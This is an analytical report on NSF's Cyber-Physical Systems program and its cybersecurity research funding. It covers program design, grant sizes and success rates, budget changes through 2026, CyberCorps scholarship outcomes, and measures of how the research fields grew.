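NSF was also well into planning the program when the Summit began. Wing's slides describe a solicitation "under construction", expected that summer, with the computing and engineering directorates working together. Its design was still open. Wing asked the participants for a research agenda, a plan for carrying it out, and a sensible range of award sizes, and told them NSF could use their report to shape a broad new initiative. According to CPS-VO's *CPS Summit*, one discussion group considered which disciplines to include,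 what types of projects would work best, and how researchers should keep in touch during the program.

Wing also asked people to think beyond their specialties. She told them, "We are building a new CPS community," and didn't want them to see the program as an opportunity for their existing ones. She listed 18 relevant academic disciplines, from civil engineering and robotics to probability and usability.

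### How NSF designed the program

The first solicitation, NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, had three research themes. "Foundations" covered theories and models, such as mathematics that can describe a computer's step-by-step logic and a car's continuous motion together. "Methods and Tools" covered programming languages, and software for checking designs. "Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems" covered hardware, operating systems and complete systems, which researchers were supposed to use to try out results from the other two themes.

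Awards came in several sizes, with a separate award for the online hub:

| Award | Maximum per year | Maximum length | Intended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | $200,000 | 3 years | One or two investigators and one or two graduate students |
| Medium project | $500,000 | 3 years | Two or three investigators, three graduate students and one or two senior staff |
| Large project | $1 million | 5 years | A team covering several themes, or one in depth |
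| CPS Virtual Organization | $200,000 | 5 years | A single hub for the whole program |

Small and medium awards didn't last as long as a typical PhD, but NSF announced from the beginning that it would hold a competition every year if its budget allowed.

NSF had a scientific reason for joint sponsorship. It explained that computer science rests on discrete mathematics, which deals with separate steps and values, while most of engineering uses continuous mathematics. Specialists in each field designed their part of a system with methods that the others couldn't use. They compensated by adding wide safety margins and testing the finished product, and certification had come to account for more than half the cost of some systems. NSF promised to favor research that spanned both fields. Applicants had to show that their team had all the skills the project needed, but NSF didn't require every team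 to include a computer scientist.

The solicitation also stated NSF's field-building goal, which was "to create a new research and education community" and a new group of cyber-physical professionals. Every applicant had to plan how to bring the research into teaching. Large projects also needed an outreach plan with ideas for overcoming the separation between university courses in computing and engineering.

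NSF also tried to discourage relabelling by warning that it would reject any proposal that fell entirely within the scope of an existing program. In *CPS*, a talk on the program's first year, Gill (2010) says that the program did not want research "recycled" from a single discipline, or computing merely stuck onto a physical system. Reviewers had to enforce this case by case, and a skilled applicant could presumably describe old work in the right terms.

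NSF expected to make up to 40 awards but received 642 proposals, for 526 research projects and the hub. It funded 58 of the projects, or 11%, with help from that year's economic stimulus money. Of these, 30 were small, 26 medium and two large, so the program began by spreading money across many groups rather than concentrating it in centers. Gill attributed the demand to several years of workshops and exploratory funding, to NSF's publicity at conferences, and to the stimulus, which encouraged people to apply. The number of proposals is therefore a poor measure of how many people already worked on the subject.

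### Giving the researchers places to meet

The CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO) was the most unusual part of the design. NSF wanted it to share results, software and teaching material, run tutorials, and collect difficult problems from companies, which could take part at their own expense. Vanderbilt University won the award, and NSF didn't hold another competition for it. Such a grant may produce no discoveries, but it pays for work that an individual professor has little reason to do, such as keeping other people's software available after their projects end. The CPS-VO website includes records of workshops from as late as 2022.

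NSF also made attendance at an annual PI meeting part of the program and required every project to set aside travel money for its researchers and graduate students. The first meeting was in Arlington, Virginia, on August 10–12, 2010, about a year after the first grants began. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the meeting combined presentations from funded projects with government and industry panels and discussion groups. CPS-VO's *National CPS PI Meeting 2010* lists an adviser from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the speakers. A student working on surgical robots could therefore hear from people who worked on buildings or reactors, which would be unlikely at a robotics conference.

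CPS Week began earlier, in April 2008, when existing conferences on real-time systems, sensor networks and hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions) met in St. Louis at the same time. Researchers could still publish in the conferences their departments respected while attending talks in neighboring subjects. Combining existing conferences was an easy way to assemble a community, and NSF held the Summit at CPS Week because many of the right people were already there.

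The International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS) followed in 2010, and Gill congratulated the community on it that April. ICCPS gave researchers a place to publish papers specifically about cyber-physical systems, which CPS Week and the PI meetings could not provide. A paper that is half control theory and half software can easily disappoint reviewers in both subjects, but ICCPS was meant for work that combined them.

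### Did the organizers win the grants?

A program that begins this way invites suspicion, because the professors who advise an agency on what to fund may also receive the money. The records support part of this suspicion, since they show that a small group set the agenda. Fourteen academics organized the Summit, and nine of them had written or contributed to the white paper from Cancún. Thirteen had taken part in the Austin workshop as organizers, committee members, speakers or sponsors.

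People also moved easily between working at NSF and advising it. Wei Zhao contributed to the white paper, sponsored the Austin workshop as the director of an NSF division, and then helped organize the Summit as a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Michael Branicky served on the Austin program committee while at Case Western Reserve University and later joined the NSF team that ran the first competition.

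The grants were much less concentrated. Gill's talk names investigators on 32 of the 58 research projects, and the award records in CPS-VO's *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* add four more. Five of these 36 projects name someone who had organized or spoken at the Austin workshop or helped organize the Summit:

- Insup Lee worked on coordinating medical devices.
- Stankovic worked on the foundations of cyber-physical networks.
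- Kang Shin of the University of Michigan studied how the computing and physical sides of a system affect each other.
- George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania worked on wireless networks for industrial control.
- Jay Bayne of Meta Command Systems, who had spoken in Austin as an industry representative, joined a project on locating devices and timing their actions.

The true share could be higher than five in 36, because the records leave out 22 projects and shorten some lists of team members, and the count excludes people who only attended the workshops. But most of the known awards went to teams that included no workshop organizers or speakers.

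It is harder to tell whether the organizers had an advantage when they applied. Twenty academics helped organize the Austin workshop, the Summit or both, and four of them are on the 36 known projects. With a success rate of 11%, about two of the 20 would have won if each had joined one proposal, and about four if each had joined two, the most NSF allowed. Without the names of the unsuccessful applicants, nobody can rule out either favoritism or luck. The organizers were also prominent researchers who might have done well in any competition.

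The complaint fits the hub better. The Summit's organizers had asked how researchers should stay in touch, and NSF created a single award for that purpose. The award went to Vanderbilt, and Vanderbilt professor Janos Sztipanovits had helped organize both the Austin workshop and the Summit. But a hub needs to be run by people the rest of the field knows, and those people were likely to come from the same group.

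Expert review offered only partial protection, because NSF let people who had applied for one size of project review proposals for another if they had no other conflict of interest. Someone applying for a small grant could therefore help decide who received medium grants. Excluding every applicant would have left NSF short of qualified reviewers, since there were 642 proposals and the subject was new.

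The main defense of the organizers is that when a field is new, few people understand its problems well enough to write an agenda, and those who do are often among the best qualified to do the research. If NSF had barred them from applying, it would have lost some of its strongest candidates, and other experts would have had less reason to help. The workshop discussions were also published, and NSF held a public information day in December 2008, more than two months before proposals were due, so outsiders could find out what the agency wanted.

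The defense is more convincing for the grants than for the agenda. Few people were experts in cyber-physical systems as a whole, but the country had plenty of civil and mechanical engineers who understood bridges and engines. The original group, however, came out of a conference on real-time computing. Even after the first awards, Gill listed getting engineering and the physical disciplines more involved among the important tasks ahead. NSF later did more to help newcomers, and CPS-VO's *CPS Workshops by Topic* lists meetings in 2014 and 2017 for researchers who had not yet won a grant from the program. The 2017 workshop was meant to teach them what NSF expected in a successful proposal.

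## How much money did the programs spend, and how steady was it?

NSF spent about $20 million a year on cybersecurity research around 2002. By fiscal year 2021 its cybersecurity budget had reached $139 million, but more than 40% of that came from the education directorate, which pays for scholarships. The program on cyber-physical systems (CPS) offered about $30 million for new projects in its first competition and again in 2024, when that amount was worth nearly a third less because of inflation.

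The early cybersecurity figures in the table come from testimony and press reports, including *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Cybersecurity Research and Development* (2003) and Nextgov's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending*. For later years, NSF gave a total for Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) in its annual budget requests, for example in *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*. The conversions to 2026 dollars are approximate because they use consumer prices and assume a 3% rise from 2025 to 2026.

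| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Dollars of the day (millions) | 2026 dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2002 | Security research across several programs | 20 | 37 |
| 2003 | Cybersecurity research programs | 28 | 50 |
| 2003 | All NSF investment in cybersecurity | 53 | 95 |
| 2004 | Cyber Trust awards | 31 | 54 |
| 2005 | Cyber Trust program | 30 | 51 |
| 2010 | Trustworthy Computing, planned | 67 | 102 |
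| 2012 | SaTC, NSF total | 113 | 163 |
| 2013 | SaTC, NSF total | 108 | 153 |
| 2014 | SaTC, NSF estimate | 125 | 174 |
| 2015 | SaTC, NSF total | 125 | 174 |
| 2016 | SaTC, NSF total | 130 | 179 |
| 2017 | SaTC, NSF total | 137 | 184 |
| 2018 | SaTC, NSF total | 134 | 177 |
| 2019 | SaTC, NSF total | 135 | 174 |
| 2021 | SaTC, NSF total | 139 | 170 |
| 2009 | CPS, amount on offer | 30 | 46 |
| 2013 | CPS, NSF offer for each yearly competition | 32 | 45 |
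| 2024 | CPS, NSF offer | 30 | 32 |
| 2009–2025 | CPS, yearly average of all awards | 50 | 66 |

### Why figures for the same program differ

The two figures for 2003 come from the same hearing. The committee's staff put NSF's cybersecurity research programs at $28 million, while Rita Colwell, the agency's director, said NSF had doubled its investment in cybersecurity to $53 million. Colwell was evidently counting more, probably scholarships and related research elsewhere in the agency. The $30 million for Cyber Trust in 2005 covers only one program, so the difference between it and Colwell's figure doesn't show that NSF cut its spending.

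The SaTC totals also mix research with education. The total grew by almost $10 million between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, all of it in the education directorate. That directorate's share includes CyberCorps, a scholarship program that trains cybersecurity workers, most of whom will not go on to lead research labs. The other directorates, whose funding matters most for building an academic field, together had about $80 million in 2016 and $79 million in 2021, a cut of about 12% after inflation.

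NSF eventually spent more on CPS than its solicitations offered. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program* (Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, 2025) counts about $856 million across 1,424 awards from 2009 to 2025. That averages $50 million a year, compared with about $30 million in the solicitations. Part of the difference came from economic stimulus money that enlarged the first competition. The program also began accepting applications for NSF's early-career grants in 2013, and the 2024 solicitation lists agriculture, highway and homeland security programs as other sources of money.

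The number of awards can overstate the number of projects, because NSF can make a separate award to each university in a collaboration. SaTC's totals are also hard to interpret. In the program's tenth year, its lead program officer, Jeremy Epstein, told NSF's news service that it had made about 200 research awards that year and more than 3,800 in its lifetime. Ten years at 200 a year would give only 2,000, so the larger number may include education awards or earlier programs.

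### What $30 million buys

NSF's 2024 solicitation for CPS offered $30.07 million for an expected 31 awards, or about $970,000 each. If a PhD student costs a grant $100,000 a year, a round figure that includes a stipend, tuition, health insurance and university overhead, the whole competition would pay for about 300 student-years. The real cost varies between universities. At $80,000 a year the money would pay for about 375 student-years, and at $120,000 about 250.

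Besides students, grants cover part of the professor's salary, postdocs, travel and equipment, and a group that works on cars or surgical robots may need a lot of equipment. If 60% of the money goes to students, $30.07 million pays for about 180 student-years. At five and a half years per degree, that is enough for 33 PhDs, at about $900,000 of program money each.

The same money can contribute to more than 33 dissertations, because students often spend a year or two on a fellowship or paid teaching. But the calculation also ignores that some of these students would have found support without the program, and that some will leave the subject when they graduate. It doesn't measure the quality of the research either.

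The average award is misleading too. The solicitation allowed small awards of up to $600,000, medium awards of up to $1.2 million, and "Frontier" awards of up to $7 million. One Frontier award at the maximum would leave an average of about $770,000 for each of the other 30 projects, and two would leave about $550,000 for each of the other 29.

A new professor costs much more to produce than a PhD. If we also assume that one graduate in five gets a faculty post and stays in the subject, each new professor costs about $4.6 million. At that price, adding 250 professors, roughly the number the president's advisers wanted for cybersecurity in 2005, would cost more than $1.1 billion in today's money. The Cyber Trust program of the time would have needed over 20 years to pay for that.

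A $600,000 grant is far cheaper if it persuades an existing professor to change subjects, as Strawn hoped Trusted Computing would do. But the professor may give the new subject only part of their attention, or drop it when the grant ends.

### How a professor builds a group

Whether a grant program can support a research group depends on the size and length of its awards and on the success rate of proposals. On average, the number of grants a professor holds at one time equals the number of proposals they submit each year, multiplied by the success rate and by the length of a grant in years.

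Under NSF's current solicitation for computing research, Future Computing Research, each person can take part in at most two proposals in any 12 months. The next table applies that limit to several success rates. The two recent rates are rough and come from a company blog post, *Congress Saves NSF from 57% Cut, Funds 10,000 New Awards* (Cummings, 2026).

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Average number of three-year grants held | Average number of four-year grants held |
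|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | NSF as a whole, recently | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 11% | First CPS competition | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 8% | Cyber Trust, 2004 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7% | NSF under the budget that the White House requested for 2026 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A grant of $200,000 a year, the middle of the typical range under the current solicitation, supports slightly more than one PhD student if 60% of it is spent on students. A professor who submits two proposals a year and wins a quarter of them, with four years of money each time, can therefore expect to support two or three students. At Cyber Trust's 2004 success rate, and with three-year grants, the same professor could expect to support about half a student.

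Professors can also apply for funding from companies, military agencies and other NSF programs, including SaTC, so most active groups don't depend on this one source. But newcomers to a field, the people a field-building program most needs to reach, have fewer alternatives.

Luck matters more when success rates are low. A professor who submits two proposals a year has about a one-in-three chance of winning nothing for two years if the success rate is 25%, and more than a 60% chance if it is 11%. These calculations treat every proposal as an independent draw, so they overstate the risk for strong applicants and for people who improve a rejected proposal. Still, a department deciding whether to hire in a new subject has to consider how a good young professor will get through two years of rejections.

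Large awards make it harder for other applicants to win funding, as Cyber Trust's centers did. In SaTC's tenth year, NSF spent $25.4 million on a few ambitious and center-scale projects, including one on the security of open-source software and another on confidential cloud computing. The same money would have paid for 42 projects of $600,000 each.

### Why short grants and PhDs fit badly together

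A three-year grant that starts in September may support a new PhD student for only two years of a degree that takes five or six. Most PhD programs admit students once a year, so a student recruited for the project may not arrive until the following September. The student then spends much of the first year on courses, begins serious research in the second, and loses the grant at the end of that year.

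The professor can avoid the delay by hiring a student already in the department, but that student probably has a topic. A one-year grant would end before a newly recruited student arrived, but it can pay a postdoc, a software engineer or a student close to finishing, so it favors existing groups. This will matter for AI Forge, whose projects are meant to be short.

NSF has varied the length of CPS awards. In the first competition, small and medium projects ran for up to three years. In 2013, according to NSF, mid-sized projects could run for three to four years and the largest for four or five. The 2024 solicitation again limited medium projects to three years but kept the longer Frontier class. The current rules allow every project up to four years, which is an improvement for most applicants. But they also cap awards at $1 million and no longer allow five-year projects, which could have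 paid for nearly a whole PhD.

Short grants let an agency try more people and stop supporting weak work sooner. A reliable series of competitions can partly make up for short awards, because a professor with a three-year grant and a good chance of winning another can support a student until graduation. The CPS program held such competitions in its early years. NSF announced in its 2010 solicitation that proposals would be due every March, and the 2011 replacement already listed a deadline in January 2012. Professors knew when they could next apply, though they could not be sure of winning.

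### Two fairly steady decades

SaTC's budget was also fairly predictable. In the years shown in the table it never fell below $108 million or rose above $139 million. Presidents sometimes requested much less, but NSF usually ended up spending more than the request:

- For fiscal year 2015 the request was $99.75 million and actual spending was $124.71 million. The request had put another $20 million for scholarships in a separate initiative, which explains most of the difference.
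- For fiscal year 2018 the request was $113.75 million and actual spending was $134.33 million.

In fiscal year 2017, by contrast, NSF spent $13 million less than it had requested. White House requests were therefore poor forecasts of the program's budget, sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

Funding was sometimes unsteady. Congress cut NSF's total budget by more than $60 million for fiscal year 2005, according to Nextgov, just as the president's advisers were asking for a large increase in cybersecurity research. A year of unusually high funding can also cause problems later. NSF used stimulus money to enlarge the first CPS competition, and 56 of the 58 projects could last at most three years. Most of those groups would have needed new grants at about the same time, after the stimulus money was gone.

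### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57% less than the $9.06 billion Congress had provided the year before. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows that the directorates that started the CPS program would have received much less than in fiscal year 2024, with computing down 65% and engineering down 75%. To protect AI, the administration requested $655 million for it across the agency, 3% more than in 2024.

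Congress rejected most of this. NSF received $8.75 billion, a cut of 3%, according to Agarwal of the Association of American Universities. Its main research account received $7.18 billion, about the same as in 2025. NSF had also tried to cap the rates at which it reimburses universities for overhead, such as buildings and administration. Lawmakers stopped it from changing those rates, the American Institute of Physics reported. A cap would have left each grant's research budget unchanged but made the grant more expensive for the university to accept.

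The administration asked for nearly the same cut again in April 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) seeks $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding and again sets aside $655 million for AI. It would also close the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which contributed $4 million a year to SaTC and is a partner in CPS. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF funding, reports that the agency would support about 94,000 people, down from more than 305,000.

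Congress protected NSF's budget better than its flow of grants. NSF made 8,377 awards in fiscal year 2025, 21% fewer than the year before, according to AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineering. The agency also cancelled thousands of existing grants that year. By April 2026 it had fallen behind its 2025 pace. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) found the decline in every directorate, with new grants and competitive renewals particularly low. The shutdown and staff cuts that led NSF to loosen its review rules probably contributed. Cummings expected 10,000 new awards for the year, but that looked optimistic by April.

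These numbers cover all of NSF, so they don't show how many cybersecurity or CPS researchers lost grants. Even so, they show that a nearly stable appropriation doesn't guarantee researchers stable funding. A professor who needs a grant to keep a student depends on Congress providing the money, the agency spending it on time, and the grant running to its planned end.

### What became of the two programs

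The CPS program lost its separate solicitation in July 2025. NSF merged it with Smart and Connected Communities, a program on technology for towns and cities that had made about $302 million in awards since 2016. The combined program joined ten others in solicitation NSF 25-543, Future Computing Research, which offers $280 million a year across all eleven. NSF hasn't promised any particular amount for CPS, though an equal split would give each of the eleven programs about $25 million.

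In a presentation for applicants, Dubey and colleagues describe the merger as a sign that the area has matured. They have a point, since the same solicitation covers algorithms and computer networking, established fields that NSF is unlikely to abandon. A subject that can compete alongside them has arguably become a normal part of computer science, which is what a field-building program should want.

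But CPS researchers have also lost money that only they could win. A department chair can no longer look up the CPS solicitation and see $30 million for the subject. Researchers who used to submit proposals separately to CPS and to NSF's core computing programs must now fit them all within a limit of two a year. The old CPS requirements are also gone, including the section in each proposal explaining its contribution to CPS. NSF still advises applicants to show that their results will be useful beyond one application, and it can return a proposal that doesn't fit the program. CPS's share of the money will depend largely on how program officers divide it, and the first few years of awards should show whether CPS keeps that share.

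NSF will not hold a PI meeting for CPS in 2026. CPS-VO's *NSF CPS Meetings* says the agency will run a series of smaller events instead, with the first expected in the fall. This may be less serious than it sounds, since the same page lists no meeting for 2020 or 2023 either. But smaller events may do less to mix researchers from different industries.

SaTC still has its own solicitation, which offers $60 million, but NSF no longer accepts education proposals for the program. The administration's last two budget requests would also cut the CyberCorps scholarships to $21.7 million, from about $63 million in 2024. SaTC's total funding has become harder to track because NSF no longer gives the program its own chapter in the annual budget request. Neither NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) nor the request for 2027 has one.

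### What an interruption does to a laboratory

A gap in funding hurts junior people first. A tenured professor keeps a salary and can wait for the next competition, but a postdoc whose contract ends in June can't, nor can the engineer who keeps the test vehicles running. A PhD student may be able to teach for a year, which slows the dissertation, or move to an adviser who has funding for a different topic. If the professor then wins a grant, the group has to recruit and train new people before it can resume its work, so a one-year gap can easily set the research back two years.

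Early cybersecurity research had such interruptions, including the discontinued programs that Spafford described and DARPA's retreat from unclassified research. But the evidence consists of a record of closed programs and testimony from people who wanted more money. It includes no data on individual students or postdocs, so it can't show how many left research because of an interruption or how many would have left anyway.

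A proposed cut can affect decisions even if it never happens. Congress was still funding NSF through a temporary measure that ran until January 30, 2026, while departments were preparing to choose the PhD students who would start that autumn and need support until about 2031. The only presidential request at the time proposed cutting the computing directorate by almost two-thirds. A cautious department could reasonably have admitted fewer students, and the later appropriation would have come too late to reverse that decision.

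Small fields are especially vulnerable to lost funding. If a university has only one security specialist, a failed grant renewal can end the graduate course, the research group and the supply of students at once. When one of 20 machine learning professors loses a grant, colleagues may be able to take on that professor's students without the students having to change subject.

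## Did the programs produce more researchers, graduates and papers?

By most measures, academic cybersecurity is several times larger than it was when NSF started its program in 2001. Research on cyber-physical systems has grown from a few workshops to more than a hundred funded groups. But there is no reliable count of researchers in either field over time, so most of the evidence comes from things that are easier to count, such as conference papers, scholarships and grants.

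### Did academic cybersecurity double by 2010?

In 2005 the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 cybersecurity specialists, and it wanted at least twice as many by the end of the decade. No official body appears to have repeated the count. The target was also ambiguous. PITAC's detailed recommendation was to double the "fundamental research community", but its summary referred to both researchers and students, and to doubling "this profession's numbers". A professor with four PhD students could count as one person under the first wording and five under the second.

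EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022) has the most useful later figures. It tracks the four main security conferences: IEEE Security & Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Researchers submitted about 400 papers to them in 2000, 3,000 in 2020 and 3,908 in 2022. Submissions grew by an average of 11% a year, doubling every six or seven years. If growth was steady, they rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2010, short of doubling.

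These figures cover the whole world, and other countries have been catching up. The ten institutions with the most papers were all American until 2014, but by 2022 half were in other countries. About 70% of the papers accepted in 2022 still had at least one author based in the US. Even if every submission in 2000 had a US-based author and only 70% did in 2022, the number of submissions with one would have risen almost sevenfold.

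Conference reviewers may be closer to PITAC's idea of a specialist, because most are established researchers. In 2022 the four conferences had about 870 places on their committees, or one reviewer for every 4.5 submissions. In 2005 they had one for every 8.8, so the committees have grown about twice as fast as the submissions. Some people filled several places (47 served on at least three of the four committees), and many worked abroad or for companies. Still, the number of places is more than three times PITAC's estimate of specialists at all American universities.

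NSF's grants allow a rough estimate for the United States alone. In 2022, the agency had more than 1,000 active awards in its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) program. If nobody led more than two, at least 500 people were leading cybersecurity projects, which is about PITAC's target. But not all of them were security specialists, since the program also included social scientists and educators, according to George Washington University's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace First PI Meeting Summary Report*.

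American universities had therefore very probably passed PITAC's target by 2022, but the evidence can't settle whether they did so by 2010.

### Counting papers and authors

As of 2022, EURECOM's data included 5,648 papers by 9,922 people. Other counts are far larger, including one of more than 90,000 active authors since 1949, cited in *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026). The totals differ mainly because people disagree about which publications belong to the field. Demir and colleagues studied about 13,000 papers from 11 conferences, and left out journals and conferences on cryptography.

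Both totals are also cumulative, so a student who wrote one paper in 2003 and then left research counts as much as a professor who has published every year since.

Larger teams can raise the number of authors even if the amount of research stays the same. If the average team grows from two people to four, the same number of papers will list twice as many names. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) found that teams grew at two smaller conferences, one on how people use security tools and the other on financial cryptography. Over the whole period, teams averaged about four authors at the first and three at the second.

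Only 4% of the papers accepted in 2022 came entirely from newcomers to the four conferences, and EURECOM found that this share had been falling. That could mean that outsiders find it hard to break in, but the share also depends on team size. If half of all authors were newcomers and teams formed at random, a quarter of two-person teams would consist entirely of newcomers, compared with about 3% of five-person teams. Most students also write their first paper with an adviser who has published before, so a field can train plenty of new people while this share falls.

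Counting professors would be a more direct test. CSRankings, a website that compares computer science departments by their publications, lists faculty who publish in security. But as EURECOM points out, it credits all of a professor's papers to their current university. If a professor moves from Germany to Stanford, Stanford also gets credit for the papers they wrote in Germany. The site therefore can't show how many security professors American universities had in 2010.

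Most of the conferences are older than NSF's program. Of the 11 that Demir and colleagues studied, eight began before 2001, including all four main ones, so researchers already had places to publish when the program began. The two newest conferences, from 2006 and 2016, are Asian and European counterparts of American ones.

The field has also become broader. Demir and colleagues used software that groups papers by their wording, and found five research topics in the 1980s and about 100 by 2023. PITAC wanted this kind of change, because it had worried that a small community would have to leave some topics unstudied. The method may explain part of the increase, since a larger collection of papers gives the software more material to divide. The share of women among authors stayed roughly constant over the four decades.

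None of these counts accounts for the growth of computer science as a whole. Submissions to the main security conferences increased by 11% a year, but security became a larger part of computing only if the rest of computing grew more slowly. Security's share of all computing papers, or of all computer science professors, would better measure whether security became more important within universities.

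### CyberCorps

CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. In return, students must work in government, or in certain related jobs, for as long as the scholarship lasted. The program started with 31 students in 2001. By October 2025, 6,146 had enrolled and 5,341 had graduated, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) that NSF had spent about $621 million on 4,707 scholarships, or about $132,000 each.

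CyberCorps trains far more practitioners than researchers. Between 2018 and 2025 about 55% of its graduates earned master's degrees, 40% bachelor's degrees and 3.5% doctorates. If the share of doctorates was the same in earlier years, the program has supported fewer than 200 PhDs, or about eight a year. The jobs that graduates took show the same emphasis:

| First employer after graduation | Graduates | Share |
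|---|---|---|
| Department of War, including the National Security Agency | 1,970 | 42% |
| Other federal departments | 632 | 13% |
| Other federal agencies, Congress and the courts | 425 | 9% |
| Department of Energy laboratories | 478 | 10% |
| Other federally funded research centers, state and local governments, and similar employers | 1,203 | 25% |
| Universities, as cybersecurity educators | 16 | 0.3% |

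Only 16 graduates, about one in 300, went straight into university teaching, although the law would allow one in ten. That count leaves out people who become professors later. For example, Sagar Samtani, whom the program added to its hall of fame in 2022, is a professor at Indiana University, which isn't one of the 16 graduates' employers. Even if several times as many graduates eventually became professors, they would be a small part of the program.

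The professors who run CyberCorps at their universities told CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that they wanted room for more PhD students. They also wanted NSF to judge the program by something other than whether every graduate gets a federal job.

### How well did the scholarships work?

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates found an approved job, but the rate falls to about 88% if it includes the 410 graduates who were still looking and were within the 18 months the program allows. Leaving them out makes sense in an ordinary year, since about four in five graduates have started work within six months, but it hides the problem when the government stops hiring. NSF's breakdown by year is also unreliable, because the yearly figures add up to 4,056 placements while the same table gives a total of 4,724.

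GAO's 2022 audit found that NSF and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which helps run the program, had fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six. Congress wanted to know how long graduates stay in their first jobs, so OPM surveyed them, but only 32% to 50% answered. If those who had left government were less likely to reply, the surveys would have made the program look better than it was. OPM has since changed its records system to collect this information, but didn't finish until May 2025, too late for NSF's latest report.

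According to GAO's figures, 64% of graduates had gone to federal executive agencies by October 2021, short of the 70% minimum set by law. Another 24% worked at national laboratories and other federally funded research centers. Many of these labs and centers do government security work, so the shortfall matters more for legal compliance than for national security.

In a five-year evaluation that OPM completed in 2025, 72% of supervisors said CyberCorps graduates were better employees than other people in similar jobs. This is encouraging, but OPM helps run the program it evaluated. Universities also choose scholarship holders competitively, so many graduates might have done well without the money.

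In 2025 many students could no longer get the government jobs they had promised to take. Agencies including NASA began cancelling job offers in February (Defense One, 2025). A graduate who finds no approved job in time has to repay the scholarship as a loan. In November, OPM was planning to give graduates as a group more time (Nextgov/FCW, *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students*, 2025). NSF stopped enrolling new students that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

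The program had struggled to place students before. NSF's *Federal Cyber Service* records an August 2003 workshop on the problem, held when the first students were only just graduating. Tying scholarships to government service gives agencies a supply of trained people, but it also makes students depend on hiring decisions that they and their universities don't control. The service obligation also applies to PhD students who hope to become professors.

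NSF renamed the program CyberAICorps in 2026 and announced the first awards under the new name on July 28. Projects can now train students to use AI in cybersecurity or to protect AI systems from attack. The change came after Congress asked NSF to study an AI scholarship program modeled on CyberCorps. NSF had already put more than $13 million into projects combining AI and cybersecurity in 2025. Professors at three universities are also using CyberCorps money to develop six courses, including one on AI alignment. The renamed program may do more to add AI safety courses than AI safety professors, because it still aims to place graduates in government.

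### University centers and courses

The National Security Agency (NSA) designates colleges and universities as National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set the standards for their courses. Colleges can earn separate designations for cyber defense, cyber operations and research. In September 2024, a group of professors, with support from NSF and the NSA, finished developing the standards for a new designation covering AI and cybersecurity.

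The designations are better evidence about teaching than about research. Community colleges can qualify, and NSF reports that many more have done so since Whatcom Community College in Washington State created a mentoring program for applicants. This helps employers who need technicians. But a college can earn a designation for its teaching without having any PhD students, so the total number of centers is a poor measure of the size of the research community.

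Researchers at NSF's anniversary meeting in 2022 disagreed about how much teaching had improved, as Landwehr and colleagues record. Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University thought education was getting better, partly because accreditation rules now require security throughout a computer science degree. Trent Jaeger of Pennsylvania State University saw slow progress, but found that final-year students in his class were still happy to use programming functions with well-known security flaws. Gene Tsudik of the University of California, Irvine, said of cryptography teaching, "we just suck!" The meeting celebrated two decades of NSF funding, so the speakers had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

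### Cyber-physical systems

NSF's 1,424 awards for cyber-physical systems (CPS) represent fewer than 1,424 separate research projects. For example, one page of the online directory at CPS-VO has 23 entries but only 19 research projects. Two projects are listed twice because each has two lead researchers, one entry is for student travel, and another is for organizing a meeting of principal investigators. A single page is too small a sample to correct the total.

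The PI meetings give a better idea of who was active. NSF sponsored the fourteenth in Nashville on March 13 and 14, 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *2025 NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting*. The list of posters on CPS-VO has 133 entries from 123 lead researchers, about twice the 58 projects that NSF funded in its first competition. The list isn't a full count of attendance, because students and officials also came and some grant holders may not have presented a poster.

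The list is also evidence that universities were hiring. Of the 133 posters, 32 came from projects with NSF's CAREER awards, which support junior professors for about five years, and another four came from a program for researchers just starting out. More than a quarter of the posters thus came from people early in their careers, though their departments may have hired them as specialists in robotics or control rather than in CPS.

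The posters' subjects have spread well beyond real-time computing, from which CPS grew. Nineteen of the posters concern farming or fish farming, including heat stress in dairy cattle, the health of honey bees and machines that pick apples. After the first competition, Gill had wanted to involve more of the physical disciplines, and the program evidently did. But an animal scientist who helps put sensors on cows may not think of themselves as a CPS researcher, and one poster was about aligning large language models, which has no obvious connection to a physical system. The list is therefore a better measure of how many groups the program reached than of how many people identify with the field.

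CPS researchers also have lasting places to meet. Their own conference, ICCPS, began after NSF's program, unlike the main security conferences. CPS Week, since renamed CPS-IoT Week to include the Internet of Things, was still running in 2025, and NSF was still paying for students to attend. The survival of these events is better evidence of a community than their launch was, but it doesn't show how much they have grown.

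Neighboring fields have also started to treat CPS as part of their own work. At the 2022 anniversary meeting, Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington recalled that 20 years earlier, research on CPS security had been a young field outside the main security conferences. By 2022, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed it among the topics it wanted papers on. Kohno works on the subject and counted this as an achievement of the research community, but anyone can check the conference's list.

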